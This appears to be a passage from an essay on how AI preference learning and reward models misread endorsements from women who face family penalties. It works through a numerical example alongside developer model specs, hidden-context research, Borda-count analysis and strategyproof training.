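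Suppose a ministry asks an assistant whether to repeal the rule against wives working. The assistant would do better to explain that many women support the rule because wives who work lose their families' protection. Saying only that most women support it would leave out what the ministry most needs to know. This explanation is not advice to repeal the rule at once. Enoch warns that taking away a person's best available option without changing what made it the best adds insult to injury. The women's statements are good evidence that a reform should secure their protection first.

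### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to treat users' wishes. One aim of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to create models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and ...". The company has since made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is.

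OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an earlier account of the reasoning. The company wants to benefit humanity, but it wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The chain consists of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern resembles Narayan's worry about outsiders who grade other people's autonomy, and it applies directly to a developer tempted to build Enoch's criterion into a model.

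Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic says Claude should generally lean towards the person's autonomy.

These principles support writing the woman's letter, and they would equally support helping her accept the job, even though accepting is more dangerous. They also allow an assistant to do more than obey. In an older post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that its models "should empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. An assistant seems to do both if it asks whether the woman would like to hear about work she could do at home and drops the subject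 if she says no.

The idea that instructions are a signal of what people value needs qualifying. The woman's instruction is an excellent signal of what she wants the assistant to do today, but a poor signal of how much she would like to work, and no signal of whether she thinks other wives should face the same choice. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, but her case doesn't justify ignoring what she says. The assistant should follow her instruction and infer very little from it about her values.

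### How deference can keep a norm in place

If developers don't distinguish between these acts, deferring to people's current choices may entrench a norm that people endorsed only because they had no alternative. The norm can persist even after the penalty that produced it is gone.

In an earlier example, a wife also values being among the other wives of her village. Even if every family promises to protect wives who work, only 27% of wives take jobs when they expect the others to stay at home, compared with 95% when they expect most of the others to work. These promises remove the original limit, but a village where wives have always stayed at home can remain that way because the wives' choices confirm what everyone expected. A village where most wives work would also sustain itself, and it would be better for a typical wife, whose choice would be worth 5 to her instead of 4.

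An assistant in the first village would learn from its users that about three-quarters of wives prefer to stay at home. It would correctly predict what each would choose, given what the others were doing. If it then based its advice to new users on this preference, or told them that women there generally prefer to stay at home, it would strengthen the expectation that keeps wives at home. The next round of data would look the same, and the developers could take this stability as proof that they had found a value.

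The model is too simple to show how often this happens, but parts of it are realistic. The Saudi men in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues held back because they underestimated how many others agreed with them, and accurate information changed what some of them did. A deferential assistant could do something similar by asking women whether they would take a job if most of their neighbours did, and telling later users how many had said yes. Each woman would still decide for herself, with a better idea of what the others might do.

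Refusing to defer is more immediately dangerous, because a woman can lose her family's protection as soon as an assistant acts against her wishes. Recording her bargain as a value does harm more slowly, but the harm spreads to people who never spoke to the assistant. Developers can guard against both by having the assistant act on her decision and by keeping the date, the options she had and the penalty she faced in the training record. When families in her village stop punishing wives who work, developers will know which endorsements to ask about again.

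## Pooling endorsements from people with different options

When developers combine answers from people with very different options, the total can suggest a preference that none of them holds.

Suppose 100 women have identical values, with paid work worth 1 to each and family protection worth 2. Seventy of them would lose that protection if they took a job, so they choose between home with protection, worth 2, and work without it, worth 1. As in the earlier calculation for a single woman, 73% choose home. The other 30 would keep their protection either way, so they choose between home, worth 2, and work, worth 3, and only 27% choose home.

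So about 51 women in the first group and 8 in the second stay at home. If the dataset records only "home" or "work", it shows 59 for home and 41 for work.

All 100 women rank the three situations in the same order: work with protection, then home with protection, then work without it. But a developer could easily take the 59–41 split in their answers for a majority value. A reward model fitted to the data would score "home" about 0.37 higher than "work" and predict that 41% of women work, whatever their families are like, when 27% work in the first group and 73% in the second. Or the developer might take the split for a disagreement between 59 traditional women and 41 modern ones and look for a compromise they don't need.

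The 59% mostly reflects how many families punish working wives. If 50 families did, the women would split evenly, and if 30 did, 59% would choose work. A developer who recruited labellers in another district could get the opposite majority even if the women there had the same values.

Recording what happened to each woman as well does not help much unless the data also include which options she had. The outcomes would be 59 women at home with protection, 19 working without it and 22 working with it. A learner that assumed every woman had all three options would again treat a missing option as a rejected one, and would infer that work is worth about −1 instead of 1.

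### Hidden context and the Borda count

In machine learning, the missing information is called hidden context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define it as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the money.

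They also prove the result, mentioned earlier, that standard training ranks answers by their Borda count. For an answer x from a set A, this is

$$BC(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y \in A} p(x, y)$$

Here p(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y. When the reward model fits the data as well as it can, it correctly predicts the average share of comparisons each answer wins. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so the scores must rank answers in the order of their real shares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

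Critics of this rule usually object that it can depart from average utility, as it does in the Pell Grant case, where it gives too little weight to the few students who care a great deal. For the 100 women, however, the rule nearly matches average utility. Home is worth 2 on average and work is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the true average gap is 0.4, while the reward model's is 0.37. A better method of averaging would therefore not fix the mistake, which is to average over the penalties at all.

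Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the feedback. They tested the method on a dataset in which some labellers had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when the two were mixed. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their range, the reward model ranked a harmful answer higher for 13% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25% for a standard model.

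For the women, the method would ideally give "take a job" a wide range, since a job is worth 1 to some and 3 to others. It would need more than two answers, because a 59% share on one pair fits a narrow range as well as a wide one. Even then, the range would show that something was missing, but not what. Choosing by the low end of the range would also advise every woman to stay at home, which is right for the 70 but would keep the other 30 from taking a job they could safely take.

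### Newer ways of pooling people who differ

A pooled ranking can depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons, even when people's preferences stay the same. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) found that this happened to the Borda ranking for 20% of the 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions they examined. They also prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many comparisons it has.

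Later stages of training can enlarge a small majority. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which would discard the responses of the 41 women who chose work. Even without that step, training makes a chatbot's odds of giving an answer grow exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose a chatbot starts out recommending home and work equally often, and developers multiply the scores by 5 during training. With a gap of 0.37 between the original scores, it would then recommend home 87% of the time.

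Some newer methods drop the scores and train a chatbot to give answers that do well against any rival in a head-to-head vote. This avoids forcing people's preferences into a single ranking, and Halpern and colleagues report that no method gets closer to the best average utility in the worst case. But if one answer beats every other, the basic version always gives that answer, so with 59 votes out of 100, the chatbot would always answer "stay at home".

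Other researchers try to learn more about each labeller. *PEBS* (2026) observes that pooled training fits an average rater who matches no actual person. This is true of the 100 women, since the reward model's gap of 0.37 is wrong for each of them. The classical fix, partial pooling, estimates each person separately and then pulls the estimates towards the group's average. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for comparing three answers at a time instead of two. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to answer, since they usually decide faster when they care more. Response times would not separate the two groups of women, because the gap between a woman's two options is 1 in both groups, so they should answer equally quickly.

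If enough women each chose twice, a learner could detect that they fall into two groups. About 40% would pick home both times, whereas only 35% would if they all had the same 59% chance of picking it.

This discovery could make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort labellers into clusters, by demographics or by patterns in their answers, and train a reward model for each. Such a method would find one cluster of women who prefer home by 1 and another who prefer work by 1, and would correctly predict both clusters' present choices. Its developers might believe they had respected a minority. But if every family promised its protection, the first cluster's model would still predict that 73% of those women stay at home, when 27% would. Methods designed to preserve disagreement don't distinguish between people who disagree about what matters and people who have different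 options.

### Recording people's circumstances

Economists have long faced the same problem with shoppers. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, point out that when someone has only one option, her choice reveals nothing about her preferences. They studied the deductibles households chose for their car insurance. Earlier studies of risky choices had often found people implausibly afraid of risk. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the households' choices with little fear of risk, provided that more than three in four households had not chosen from the full list of deductibles. They call for researchers to measure people's options directly.

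*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) found that allowing for unseen limits on which brands buyers considered changed which brands seemed most popular. In one market, the estimated share a brand would have if every buyer considered every brand rose from 17% to 50%, moving it from fourth place to first.

Recording the options would fix the problem in the 100-women example, because the learner could then compare the two groups and recover both values, as it could with two villages. This again works only if the groups have the same values.

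Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a user's circumstances as a confounder, something that influences both which answers she sees and which she prefers. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers than other people do. Similarly, women in strict families may ask for help refusing jobs, while women in lenient ones may ask about hours and pay. A reward model can adjust for this if developers record the circumstances, but only if people in every group have some chance of judging every kind of answer.

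A woman in a strict family cannot try working while keeping her protection, but developers can show her two answers that state the consequences. In one she takes a job and stays protected, and in the other she stays home and is also protected. Her reply would be hypothetical, but far more informative than another choice between "home" and "work".

Keeping such records could seriously compromise privacy. A woman could be in danger if her husband saw a record that she would take a job if he allowed it. Developers can reduce the risk by storing the type of penalty without her name or village, though her own account of her reasons might still identify her. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two answers from one anonymous person is enough to improve on standard training, but developers can learn from such links only how much people differ, not why. If the penalty later disappears, developers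 could ask new women in the same position instead of keeping the first woman's contact details. Some data would still be missing, because the women with the most to fear are the least likely to describe their circumstances.

Developers may harm women if they have an assistant guess a woman's options from her region, religion or education instead of asking her. Suppose all 100 women live in one district and the assistant assumes that every family there punishes working wives. If the women follow its advice, the 30 whose families would not punish them stay at home because of that assumption, and each ends up 1 worse off than she could have been.

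The assistant often doesn't need to know a woman's circumstances to advise her. It can say that the job looks like a good choice if her family will go on supporting her and a risky one if they won't, and suggest ways to find out. She can then use the part that applies to her without telling anyone which it is. But the developers still need to know the circumstances of at least some women to learn what the others value.

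### When one endorsement raises the next woman's costs

So far we have assumed that the penalties stay fixed while developers count the answers. In practice, a family deciding whether to punish a working wife may look at what other women do and say, so one woman's endorsement can help determine the penalty another woman faces.

Suppose a village council announces that 59% of women choose to stay at home. Each of the 30 lenient families will start punishing too if it sees enough support for the rule. Ten need to see more than 55%, ten need more than 60% and ten need more than 65%.

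| Families that punish working wives | Women who choose home |
|---|---|
| 70 | 59% |
| 80 | 64% |
| 90 | 68% |
| 100 | 73% |

The announcement leads the first ten families to start punishing. Ten more women then face the penalty, which raises support to 64% and leads the next ten families to join, and so on until every family punishes. The council can now report that support has grown by 14 points, although no woman's values have changed and 30 women are worse off. If only 60 families had punished at the start, support would have been just under 55% and no others would have joined.

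An assistant that passed the figure on to its users could have the same effect. The example assumes that families respond to what they believe others think, as the husbands in Madhya Pradesh seem to have done when they feared their neighbours' disapproval. We don't know how strongly they would respond to a chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation across the network increased. This is some evidence that the effects of modest interventions can spread, though cooperating in an experiment is very different from punishing a wife.

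Counting these endorsements as votes is risky because a vote should show a council what people want from a rule, and the endorsements partly reflect what the rule already does to them. The council could instead have the women vote on whether families should punish wives who work. If it only wanted to publish figures, it could report the two groups separately and say that most wives work where their families protect them.

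### Honest answers and strategic ones

None of the 100 women is voting strategically, which means misreporting preferences to sway the outcome. The Borda count is known to reward strategic voting. For example, a labeller can help their favourite answer by ranking its one close rival last.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove the incentive to misreport. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting than by reporting truthfully, whatever the other labellers do. The paper shows that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest labeller can ruin the result for everyone. But with k labellers, a strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, or 1% with 100 labellers. The proof relies on a classic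 voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

One compromise is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately and use the median, with some caution where data are sparse. A single labeller who exaggerates can't move the median far. Under extra assumptions, the method gives labellers little incentive to lie, and its results approach the best result as the number of labellers and the amount of data increase.

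The method would not help with the 100 women, because their answers are already truthful, and it would make the error larger. With enough data, it would estimate that 70 women prefer "home" by 1 and 30 prefer "work" by 1. The median woman prefers "home" by 1, so the gap in favour of home would rise from 0.37 to 1. A majority vote between two answers is also strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less, and home would win that vote too.

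Strategyproof training also doesn't help when a woman does misreport because her husband may read her answers. It removes incentives to misreport that come from her influence over the trained system. Her incentive comes from what happens at home, so she would have the same reason to praise the rule even if the developers discarded her answer.

### Three proposals for moving beyond the vote

Three recent proposals would each do something different with the 59%.

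Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to replace bare preferences with "thick models of value", which would record what people care about, why, and how it relates to the norms around them. They want to align institutions as well as AI systems, since a system that serves its operator perfectly can still do harm if the operator's goals are bad.

Someone using a thick model would ask the 100 women for their reasons, and should find that all of them value both paid work and protection, and that a norm forces 70 of them to choose. That finding would direct attention to the families and the council, who could change the norm, instead of to the women's supposed traditionalism. This is the best diagnosis of the three. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also leave a good deal to whoever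 builds the model. It is meant to identify what most people would accept as a legitimate value, and in a strict village most people might accept obedience to one's family.

*Constructive Alignment* focuses on how preferences change. It describes them as layered, with passing wants at the top, then practical goals, then identity, then lasting values. It proposes governing how AI systems influence all of these over time, so that people can endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated. A developer who took this approach would treat the first 70 women's choice of home as a practical goal that serves their wish for protection. The developer would also ask how the next survey might change if the assistant reports the 59%, a question the other two proposals could easily miss.

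The weakness is that the approach is meant to steer preferences, but in the 100-women example the underlying preferences don't change. Support for the rule rises from 59% to 73% only because more families punish. A system that tracked only support could mistake this rise for a change in the women's preferences and try to correct the women, even though it was the families' conduct that changed. To avoid this, it would need to track penalties as carefully as preferences. Somebody would also have to decide which influences on women's preferences are acceptable, and that is a lot of power to give an AI company.

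Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would replace the vote with fixed standards. Competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. They would judge advice by how well its results served the user's own goal, not by how much people liked it. By this standard, an assistant would fail one of the 30 women if it talked her out of a job she wanted and could safely take, however many labellers approved. It would also fail one of the 70 if it sent her to work without mentioning what she might lose. They also rule out deceiving people for their own good, so the assistant could not play down the penalty to get more women into work.

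This is the easiest of the three to apply to advice, and it makes fixed standards more useful than they first appear. But it is harder to apply when the assistant doesn't know a woman's circumstances. Kazeev and Phan classify the assumptions a system makes when context is missing as surface matters that can vary from place to place. If developers set the local assumption from pooled data, the 59% returns as the default, and the assistant advises every woman who gives no details as though her family would punish her. The standard works for the 100 women only if competence includes asking about the penalty or giving an answer that covers both cases.

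Fixed standards are also less help to a ministry that wants to know what women think of the rule, because a benchmark of competence doesn't measure people's views. The ministry would need something closer to the thick model's record of reasons. In the meantime, Shirali and colleagues sensibly argue that developers should treat a system trained on pooled preferences as a tool for making decisions and should not use it to represent what a population wants.
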